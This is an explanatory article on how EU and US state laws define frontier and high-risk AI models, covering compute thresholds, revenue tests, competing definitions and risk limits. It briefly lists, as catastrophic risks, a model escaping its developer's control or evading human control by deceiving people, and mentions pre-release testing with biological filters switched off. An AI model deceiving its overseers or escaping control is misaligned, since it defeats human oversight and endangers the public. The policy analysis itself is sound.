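# Defining frontier and high-risk AI models: why clear thresholds and criteria are hard to set

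## What these definitions are for and the terms they use

A frontier AI model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, able to write software, answer scientific questions and run chatbots. Since 2023, legislators in the European Union and several US states have placed extra duties on the companies that build such models. They worry that the strongest models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or could escape their developers' control. Because these duties apply only to some models, legislators have to define which ones, and they have found this hard to do.

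A developer needs a yes-or-no answer on whether the extra duty applies, preferably before training starts. Suppose a company earned $40 million last year and has just trained a large language model using 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 3 followed by 25 zeros). In December 2026, the duty presumptively applies under EU law, but it does not apply under California law.

### The basic terms

These laws define a broad class of models, then a smaller class within it. The broad class is foundation models, which California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The model underneath ChatGPT qualifies because it can both draft a contract and translate a recipe, while a program that only looks for tumours in X-rays does not, however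 good it is. The near-equivalent in EU law is the "general-purpose AI model"; European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) compares it to roughly the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.2. It is easily confused with FLOPS, which engineers also use to mean operations per second, a measure of how fast a chip runs. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of these laws, spells out the legal unit as a speed, although the laws use the total number of operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about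 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations, and 10,000 such chips running continuously would need about 116 days.

A threshold is a value that triggers a duty once something crosses it, such as the legal alcohol limit for drivers. That limit relies on a proxy, a quantity measured in place of one that is harder to measure. Legislators care about impaired driving, but no roadside instrument measures impairment directly, so police measure alcohol in the breath. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is a less direct proxy. Regulators use it as a stand-in for what a model can do, which is itself a stand-in for how dangerous the model is.

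The EU terms "high-risk" and "systemic risk" mean different things. An AI system is "high-risk" if it is used for a sensitive purpose, such as hiring, credit or policing, however powerful its model is. "Systemic risk" applies to the models themselves. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, in a copy from PPC Land (2025), describe such risks as specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and able to affect the Union market significantly. A system that ranks job applicants can therefore fall under the high-risk rules even if its model is modest, and a very powerful model can carry systemic risk before anyone puts it to a sensitive use.

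### What the label triggers

CSIS, a Washington policy institute, compared nine frameworks, including state bills, the EU's code of practice and voluntary commitments. Four duties recur in them. Developers write a safety framework explaining how they will handle severe risks, publish it (often with redactions), assess what dangerous things a given model can do, and take measures to reduce the danger. Most of the nine also include security for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which a thief could copy), and many include incident reports.

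California imposes some duties on all frontier developers and more on large ones. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Only a "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework, review it every year, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and report to the state on risks from models it uses internally. Illinois goes further by requiring its large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state to do so.

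In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for the label, or of learning that it will, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that has planned a large enough training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run ends. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Open-source models with the label also lose an exemption from some paperwork. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

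Duties like these cost money and staff time, which is one reason regulators want the class to be small. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislature says it aims to watch "the very most advanced" systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A small class also helps the regulator, since an office that receives risk assessments from only five companies has time to read them. But the legislature also acknowledges in the findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

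### Two ways to get the line wrong

Any such line can fail in two directions.

| | The law covers the model | The law does not cover the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The model warrants the duty** | Correct | Under-inclusion: a dangerous model escapes |
| **The model does not warrant the duty** | Over-inclusion: a harmless model carries the burden | Correct |

The statute decides which column a model belongs in. The row is harder to determine, because nobody can tell just by looking at a newly trained model whether it warrants the duty and so belongs in the top row. In California, a model warrants the duty because of "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level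 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* says that a definition covering too many models imposes a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk, and that a regime meant to be exceptional becomes less targeted as it spreads. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was worried about covering too few models when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in September 2024. That bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. Newsom objected, in a passage CSIS quotes, that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense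 of security" while smaller, specialised models turned out to be equally or more dangerous.

Moving a compute threshold up or down mostly trades missing dangerous models against covering harmless ones, and reducing both errors at once requires a better proxy than compute. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would cover six times as many models, adding both the dangerous and the harmless ones in that range. The count is uncertain, since Sexton, also relying on Epoch, reports at least 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025.

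### Where the term came from

The word "frontier" gained its regulatory sense largely from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and co-authors from research institutes, universities and AI companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* applied the word to highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. In the same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its definition covered large models more capable than the most advanced existing ones and did not mention danger.

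President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the term "dual-use foundation models" rather than "frontier models". It told companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No model on the market had used that many at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok 3, which the Center for Data Innovation names as the first model to pass the order's main threshold. CSIS finds that the 10^26 figure remains the reference point for most US state bills and that it was a benchmark for the negotiators who set the EU's own threshold.

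The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, again described the models they covered in words, without a compute threshold. The companies that signed, eventually 20 of them, promised to publish safety frameworks for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This was workable because the commitments were voluntary and companies could decide for themselves whether the description applied to them. The statutes that followed carry penalties, and their drafters went back to using numerical thresholds.

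### The numerical lines in December 2026

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Further test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None for the presumption; providers may contest it, and the Commission may designate models below the line | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | In force |
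| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act, US House | Same as California | Same as California | Discussion draft (August 2026) |

The thresholds in American state laws have converged. New York's original act had a $100 million floor on computing cost and a separate rule for distilled models (models trained on the outputs of a stronger one), but the March 2026 amendments replaced both with California's wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois uses the same two figures. In late October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still named only these three states as having enacted such laws. Bills in other states do not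 all follow this pattern. Massachusetts legislators have copied California, but a Michigan bill would cover a model that took more than $5 million of computing if its developer's models took over $100 million of computing in the previous twelve months.

The EU's 10^25 threshold has not changed despite more than a year of pressure. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update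 by April. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, postponing much of the regime for high-risk systems but leaving the threshold unchanged. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a round-up of EU developments dated 24 November, also mentions no change.

If the company with the 3 × 10^25 model offers it in the EU, it must notify the Commission, though it may argue that its model is an exception. The three American states' laws impose no duties on it. If its next model takes 2 × 10^26 operations, California's basic duties will apply. With $40 million in revenue, the company will not have to publish a safety framework unless a much richer company controls it, because the statute combines the revenue of affiliates.

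### Three sources of difficulty

Arguments about how to define frontier and high-risk models often confuse three problems: an unclear category, a poor measurement and a disagreement about values. Each needs a different remedy, and a fair way to tell them apart is to ask what would settle the argument.

People sometimes have not settled what they want a definition to identify. In May 2026 Sexton listed seven frontier models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4. The three models that CSIS found above 10^26 FLOP that month were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. No model is on both lists. Missing estimates may explain part of the mismatch, since CSIS could not count a model whose compute nobody had estimated, but they cannot explain why GPT-4.5 is above the compute threshold and missing from Sexton's list of state-of-the-art models. More careful counting would not make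 the lists match, because Sexton was looking for the leading models, while CSIS was looking for those that took the most computation to train.

Other arguments are about measurement. Two people may agree that the law should cover any model able to give expert help with a biological weapon, and still have no reliable way to find out which models those are. Training compute can be a misleading guide. The Center for Data Innovation points out that a developer can derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its ability at a fraction of the computation, so equally capable models end up under different rules. Campaigners and researchers complained in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check figures on compute and test results. Better tests and better access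 would settle many of these disputes.

Even with agreed definitions and perfect measurements, people would still disagree about how much harm justifies a legal duty, whose harm counts, and how many harmless models a legislature should regulate to catch one dangerous one. The EU's code of practice includes risks to fundamental rights, which the American bills leave out. Under the revenue test, a small company avoids the strictest duties even if its model is as dangerous as a large company's, which is a choice about who should bear the burden. Legislators also had to decide how many casualties make a catastrophe, which no experiment on a model could settle. American bills first set the bar at 100 deaths; California lowered it to 50 deaths or serious injuries, and New York followed.

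## Most advanced, most dangerous, or put to risky use

"Frontier model" can mean a model that is among the best of its time or one that could cause severe harm, so two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is a frontier model. The EU's term "high-risk" has a third meaning, which depends on what people use a system for. These meanings cover different models, and a legislator who worries about one but writes another into law will regulate the wrong models.

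### Among the best of its time

A relative definition compares a model with other models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. Performance can be measured with ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) or assessments of high-risk abilities. The Forum deliberately included models behind the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute to its work.

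The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to cover general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". An earlier version said "today's most advanced models", and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that without "today's", the frontier moves as models improve. The phrase is also vague, because a model might have to be level with the leader or only with a group of advanced models, whose size the signatories did not specify.

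Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act uses almost the same words. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition ranks models against each other, although the legislators were worried about danger. They reason in a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the law, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*) that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so a model with high-impact capabilities should count as presenting such risks.

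*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors inspect frontier companies. The proposal covers any general-purpose model or system that is at most a year behind the best, judged on a wide range of benchmarks. It uses capability instead of computing power or spending because capability bears more directly on risk.

Under all these definitions, a model loses the frontier label once its rivals are far enough ahead. Suppose model A is the best in the world when it comes out in January 2025, and a better model, B, comes out in June 2025. On the strict reading of the Seoul wording, A loses the label in June 2025. Under the Forum's test, A keeps it until June 2026, when B will have been in wide use for a year. The auditing paper's test gives the same date. Model A itself doesn't change during this time, so if it could talk an amateur through growing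 a dangerous virus when it was released, it can still do so when it loses the label.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the group also depends on how fast the field is moving. With a lag of one year, a model has to match last year's best score to qualify. Many of this year's models, including cheap ones, will do so when scores are rising quickly, but hardly any will when progress stalls. The group can therefore grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to danger.

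### Able to cause severe harm

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines the class by danger, as highly capable foundation models that could severely threaten public safety. The threat could be significant physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, through misuse or by accident. A model would qualify if it let a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, could produce highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader with little instruction, had unprecedented skill at attacking computer systems, or evaded human control by deceiving people.

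Anderljung and colleagues deliberately used the word "could" in their definition. Many of the precautions they propose, such as testing before release, have to happen before anyone knows what a model can do, so a definition limited to proven danger would apply too late. But "could" also brings back the relative meaning of "frontier", because the easiest way to guess whether an untested model could be dangerous is to look at how advanced it is compared with other models. They therefore advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could qualify.

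They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute and that it was unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous". They also left out narrow models, those built for one kind of task, even when dangerous.

### Put to sensitive use

According to European Parliament Research, the AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A system can be high-risk either because it is part of a product that EU safety rules cover, for example as a safety component, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The Annex III entry on employment, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that employers use to target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates.

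The European Commission gives the example of a public employment agency whose system ranks candidates for vacancies. Caseworkers with many applications to handle may rely heavily on the rankings. The Act makes exceptions for some systems with a listed purpose, but not for this one, because its rankings directly affect which candidates the agency refers to employers. The Commission does not consider which model the system runs on.

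The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU had asked two standards bodies for technical standards that companies could follow, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. Partly because of these delays, the EU postponed the rules, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* records the final approval on 29 June 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. A European employer that screens applicants with AI in December 2026 has another year before the high-risk duties begin. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although they were not in the Commission's original proposal of 2021.

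### Four cases

Quite ordinary examples can meet one definition but not another. The table assumes that nobody has put the first three models to a use on the EU's list.

| Case | Among the best of its time | Could cause severe harm (Anderljung and colleagues) | High-risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-year-old general model that still gives real help with a biological weapon | No | Yes | No |
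| A leading model with little dangerous ability | Yes | Presumably, until tests show otherwise | No |
| A narrow model that can design more harmful pathogens | No | Left out, because it is narrow | No |
| A modest model that ranks job applicants | No | No | Yes |

The two-year-old model may even have become more dangerous since its release. Anderljung and colleagues note that users can improve a released model by training it further on specialized data, telling it to reason step by step, or connecting it to a search engine and other software. An old model can also become less dangerous without changing, as defenders repair the software flaws it can find. Neither process depends on when a rival overtook the model.

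A better reason for dropping the old model is that anyone who wants such help could now get it from a newer one, but this holds only if the newer model is as easy to obtain and no better guarded. If the old model's weights are on the public internet and the newer model is behind its developer's filters, the old model is still the easier source of help with a weapon, and no one can withdraw it.

Suppose the developer of the most advanced model left virology and computer hacking out of the training data, and thorough tests found no dangerous ability. A relative definition would still cover the model, so evaluators could waste effort on it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns of similar waste from compute thresholds, which may inundate evaluators with large models that have only benign abilities. It is less certain whether the danger-based definition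 covers the model. Anderljung and colleagues include a foundation model if someone could adapt it to pose a severe risk in one narrow field, so good test results on the original would rule it out only if outsiders could not retrain it.

The narrow biology model is the most troubling of the four because it falls outside every definition. Anderljung and colleagues describe researchers who used a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. Anderljung and colleagues exclude such systems because, they argue, the harm is intended or at least foreseen, so existing or more targeted law can deal with it, and the developer's state of mind makes liability easier to establish. That reasoning fits a company that sets out to build a system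 for designing poisons, but it fits their own example badly, because that system was meant to find medicines and became dangerous when someone gave it a different goal. Brundage and colleagues, who also leave narrow systems out, suggest using several tests, any one of which is enough, with one for general capability and others for particular dangers.

A biased program that ranks job applicants poses no threat to life, but it can lead employers to reject thousands of qualified people. The harm comes from the weight employers give its rankings, so neither a benchmark score nor a count of computing operations would reveal it.

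### Are the most advanced models the most dangerous?

People who prefer a relative definition usually care about danger too. They argue that new abilities, including dangerous ones, appear first in the most advanced models, and that people understand new abilities least. Regulators and auditors have limited time, so they should look hardest at those models. Brundage and colleagues justify their own focus this way, writing that the most capable systems are, all else equal, the least well understood because they are new.

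The claim that new abilities appear first in the most advanced models has good support for skills that grow with general competence. Anderljung and colleagues report that the overall performance of language models has improved smoothly as developers used more computation and data, while particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, sometimes improved quite suddenly. Other researchers doubt that these improvements were really sudden. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a steadily improving model will score nothing until it gets every step right, and then seem to improve all at once. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) reviews this dispute. Those who believe the sudden gains are real point to tiny networks, of about 100,000 parameters, which first memorise their training examples and much later abruptly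 learn the underlying rule. The most advanced model reaches a new ability first whether the ability arrives suddenly or gradually, but the speed of its arrival affects how much warning anyone gets.

The claim is weaker for abilities that come from specialized data or tools. The drug-discovery system was not a leader in general capability. Brundage and colleagues admit that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general benchmarks. An older model connected to new software may also do something that no leading model has done.

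Abilities do not stay exclusive to the most advanced models for long, either. Anderljung and colleagues give examples, though they do not present them as typical. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind developed a language model that outperformed it. Outside researchers took two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. After Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMa model in February 2023, people posted the weights on several websites within a week. Even if every dangerous ability appeared first in the best model, it would soon exist in models that no relative definition covers.

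It is also plausible that new abilities are the least understood. Developers cannot try every task in advance, and users keep finding things that developers missed. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a company has to put a model in front of a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. But one of their examples shows that an older model can also be poorly understood. GPT-3 had been in use for years when a user discovered that the meaningless string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

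The qualification "all else equal" also matters because the leading models attract the most testing. In their survey of outside assessments, Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with independent evaluators and government institutes, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. They knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before its release. A second-tier model that nobody has examined may well be less understood than the leading one.

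So the argument is a good reason to examine the most advanced models first, but not to stop guarding a model that has proved dangerous when a better one comes out. A regulator who wants early warning can reasonably use a relative definition, since there is less to learn from last year's models. But keeping safeguards in place for as long as the danger lasts requires a definition based on the danger itself. Anderljung and colleagues expected something like this. They wrote that once people had identified systems with dangerous abilities, it would be possible to pick out training runs likely to produce the same abilities, even if those runs fell short of the state of the art.

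### Which harms count

A danger-based definition needs a list of harms, and the lists differ.

| Harm | California's SB 53 | The four risks named in the EU code of practice | Anderljung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Chemical and biological |
| Cyberattacks | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control over the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
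| Manipulation or disinformation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination or surveillance | No | No | No |

In California, a single incident must also cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a criminal directs a model step by step through a cyberattack on a hospital network and 60 patients die, the statute's definition, as worded in the copy at AGORA, seems to exclude that risk because a human was supervising. If a model runs 10,000 separate frauds by itself and takes $200,000 from each victim, the total is $2 billion, but it is hard to call that a single incident. The statute also excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, however many people they affect.

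The European list comes from the Center for Data Innovation, which describes the code as narrowing systemic risk to those four. CSIS found that the code also covers risks to fundamental rights. Both descriptions can be right, because every signatory must assess the four risks named in the code and is also told to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

Critics object that lists like these concentrate on spectacular disasters and leave out discrimination and surveillance, which AI systems already make easier. Koessler and colleagues mention Helfrich's 2024 accusation that the term "frontier AI" promotes a particular worldview. The Center for Data Innovation accepts that frontier laws are not designed to protect privacy or civil rights, but replies that other laws do so, naming Colorado's statute and California's rules on automated decisions, and amendments to the Illinois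 Human Rights Act. Unlike frontier laws, which apply to how developers build a system, these laws apply to how people use it.

The reply is strong for discrimination. A crude model can discriminate as badly as an advanced one, so a law limited to the most capable models would miss most of the systems that sort job or loan applicants. The reply is weaker for surveillance, because a government that records millions of conversations gains much more from them if it has a model capable enough to understand them all. The reply also depends on the other laws being in force. Only three American states have such laws, and the EU's rules on hiring systems don't apply for another year. Where no such law is in force, if the frontier statute leaves these harms out, no AI law covers them.

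### How much risk is too much

Even if everyone agreed on the harms, they would still have to agree on how likely a harm must be before a model counts as dangerous, since almost any capable model has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the AI Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A risk threshold sets a limit on that combination.

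Other industries have used risk limits for decades, and Koessler and colleagues collected some of them. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death from each plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, operators in many industries must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which typically means adding safety measures until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

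Regulators set very different limits on the risk of rare events that kill many people at once. For an event with 1,000 deaths, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances makes a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable, while a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations is 100,000 times stricter, at 1 in a billion. Both limits are judgments about how much risk people should have to accept, so better measurement would not reconcile them.

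A company could apply a risk threshold to an AI model directly, by estimating the model's risk and holding back its release if the estimate is too high. Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on an indirect method. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then traces the steps by which a model might lead to harm. For a biological attack, these would include getting the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it and releasing it. The company then works out how much help a model could give before the risk passed the limit. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold that triggers safeguards.

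They prefer the indirect method because nobody can yet estimate the risk of an AI model reliably. Aviation regulators have records of past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have few incidents to learn from, and while companies know what their models can do, governments know more about who might want to misuse them. A strict limit on estimated risk would also tempt a company to produce low estimates. Even so, setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It also lets the company compare different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, in the same units.

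Few companies seem to have taken the advice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which include neither the likelihood nor the severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 4% on setting a risk tolerance. The company ruled out "severe harm" without defining it and promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level without saying what that was. The evaluators wanted it to state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of damage.

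Many developers instead look at marginal risk, the difference that their model makes compared with some baseline. This is sensible up to a point, since cyberattacks happened before AI and a developer should not have to answer for all of them. But if each company's baseline already includes its competitors' models, every release can look like a small step. If each release raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of its current level, the chance would be more than ten times as high after 25 releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. California's legislators blocked one version of it. Under SB 53, a developer may disregard the risk from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, such as in a textbook, but not if the only other sources are foundation models, such as the one behind a rival's chatbot.

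A limit for each model also does not account for the number of models. American regulators of rocket launches faced a similar problem. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards (flying debris, toxic gas and blast), and later replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. If they had instead divided the same danger into thirty hazards and kept the limit of 30 in a million for each, they would have unintentionally allowed ten times as much risk.

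An AI model with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people has an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year, which many people would accept for a useful technology. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by Epoch AI that over 200 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2030. If 200 models each carried this risk independently, the expected toll would be 20 deaths a year. The chance that at least one of them would cause such an event would be 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200, or about 2%, in a given year and about 18% over ten years.

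Independent failure is a strong assumption. If all 200 models shared one flaw and failed together, the yearly chance of any event would fall back to 1 in 10,000, but the event would kill 200,000 people, so the expected toll would still be 20 a year. If the danger came from a few terrorists who needed only one model and could use any of the 200, the 200th model would add almost no risk, and summing the risks would overstate the total.

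People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. The 20 expected deaths a year represent a 1-in-50 yearly chance of a thousand people dying at once. Some people may accept that risk for a technology that speeds up medical research, but many regulators set separate limits for events that kill groups. A regulator who wanted to keep the combined yearly risk from all 200 models within 1 in 10,000 would have to hold each model to about 1 in 2 million, and nobody can yet estimate a single model's risk that precisely.

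## Model, modified version, system or developer

A limit on the risk from each model is usable only if people agree on what counts as one model. Suppose a company trains a large language model in January and trains it further in March to write better code. In May it sells an agent that runs on the March model, searches the web and keeps notes between sessions. A lawyer could count one model or two, or could decide that the law should apply to the agent or to the whole company, and each answer would give duties to different people.

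A model is a set of trained weights and the design of their network. A modified version is a model that someone has trained further, compressed or merged with another model. A system is one or more models plus the software around them, such as tools, a memory and standing instructions. The developer is whoever trained the model. EU law, however, places its duties on a "provider", who develops a model or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. If a bank pays a laboratory to train a model and then sells it under the bank's own name, the bank is the provider. California's duties fall on whoever trained the model or initiated the training, a description that fits the laboratory at least as well as the bank.

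A company can become the provider of a model it had no part in making. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are a non-binding account of how the Commission will apply the AI Act. Under them, if a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market but another firm builds the model into a product and sells that product there, the second firm counts as the model's provider.

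### General or narrow

Neither the EU's rules on models nor California's frontier law covers a narrow model, however much computation was used to train it. The AI Act's rules on models apply only to those that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission thought it infeasible to list the tasks, so its guidelines give a rough test instead. A model probably counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language (written or spoken), or images or video from text. Providers of general-purpose models have duties on documentation and copyright. The heavier duties for systemic risk start at 10^25 operations.

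The figure comes from a recital in the Act, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. To convert this into a number of operations, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of very roughly that size. The resulting threshold matches model size only loosely. A model with 3.8 billion parameters was just under the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22, while one with only 600 million parameters was above it, at 1.3 × 10^23. The smaller model used more compute because its developer had trained it on eleven times as much text. The Commission included the type of output because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

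The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech passes the test, since it produces text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The same is true of a model that generates songs with lyrics. Chess and weather models fail the test because of their output. A model below 10^23 can still be general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile. The Commission wanted a test that small companies could apply easily, without having to judge whether a model does a wide range of things well. Most of them can, but a developer with an unusual model still has to make that judgment.

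A model trained with 10^24 operations only on protein sequences outputs strings of letters, each standing for an amino acid. The Commission counts computer code as text but does not mention proteins, so it is unclear whether such a model generates language. Either way, a model that can only design proteins falls under the exception for narrow models. Even with 10^26 operations, it would not be presumed to pose systemic risk, because that presumption applies only to general-purpose models. California's law would not cover it either, because it covers only models that are trained on a broad data set and adaptable to many tasks.

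General models can now do some of the same work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. For each of five target proteins, some of the designs bound in laboratory tests. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein model, reported 19%, though in a separate experiment. On a computer benchmark, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. The released GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

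The AI Act treats a clearly general-purpose model like GPT-6.2 differently from a clearly specialised one like RFdiffusion, even where they are about equally good at the same task. A reasonable argument for this is that a general model can also explain the biology, write the software and help plan the laboratory work, so a person needs less expertise to use it. But general models also make specialised tools easier to use. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), testers who had switched off OpenAI's biological content filters found that the model excelled at running protein-design workflows and reproducing published biological AI tools. If a general model can operate or rebuild a specialised one, it is risky to exempt the specialised one on the ground that only experts can use it.

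Some models are hard to classify as either general-purpose or narrow. OpenAI's specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro, accepts prompts of 64,000 tokens, and OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that it improved with size and data much as language models do. Suppose a developer made such a model by training its own general model on proteins until it lost most of its other skills. The result would be narrow, judged by what it can do. But the Commission regards a developer's later work on its model as part of that model's lifecycle, so the result would be a version of a general-purpose model.

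### When a changed model becomes a new one

The Commission treats a change differently depending on who makes it. When a provider changes its own model, it still counts as the same model. The model's life begins with the large pre-training run (the main training on a broad mass of data) and includes everything the provider does to it afterwards. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, an earlier draft would have treated the result as a new model if the provider's changes used more than a third of the original compute. The final rule instead adds the compute from later training to the model's total. If a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and later spends 2 × 10^24 on improving it, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the model is presumed to be one with systemic risk.

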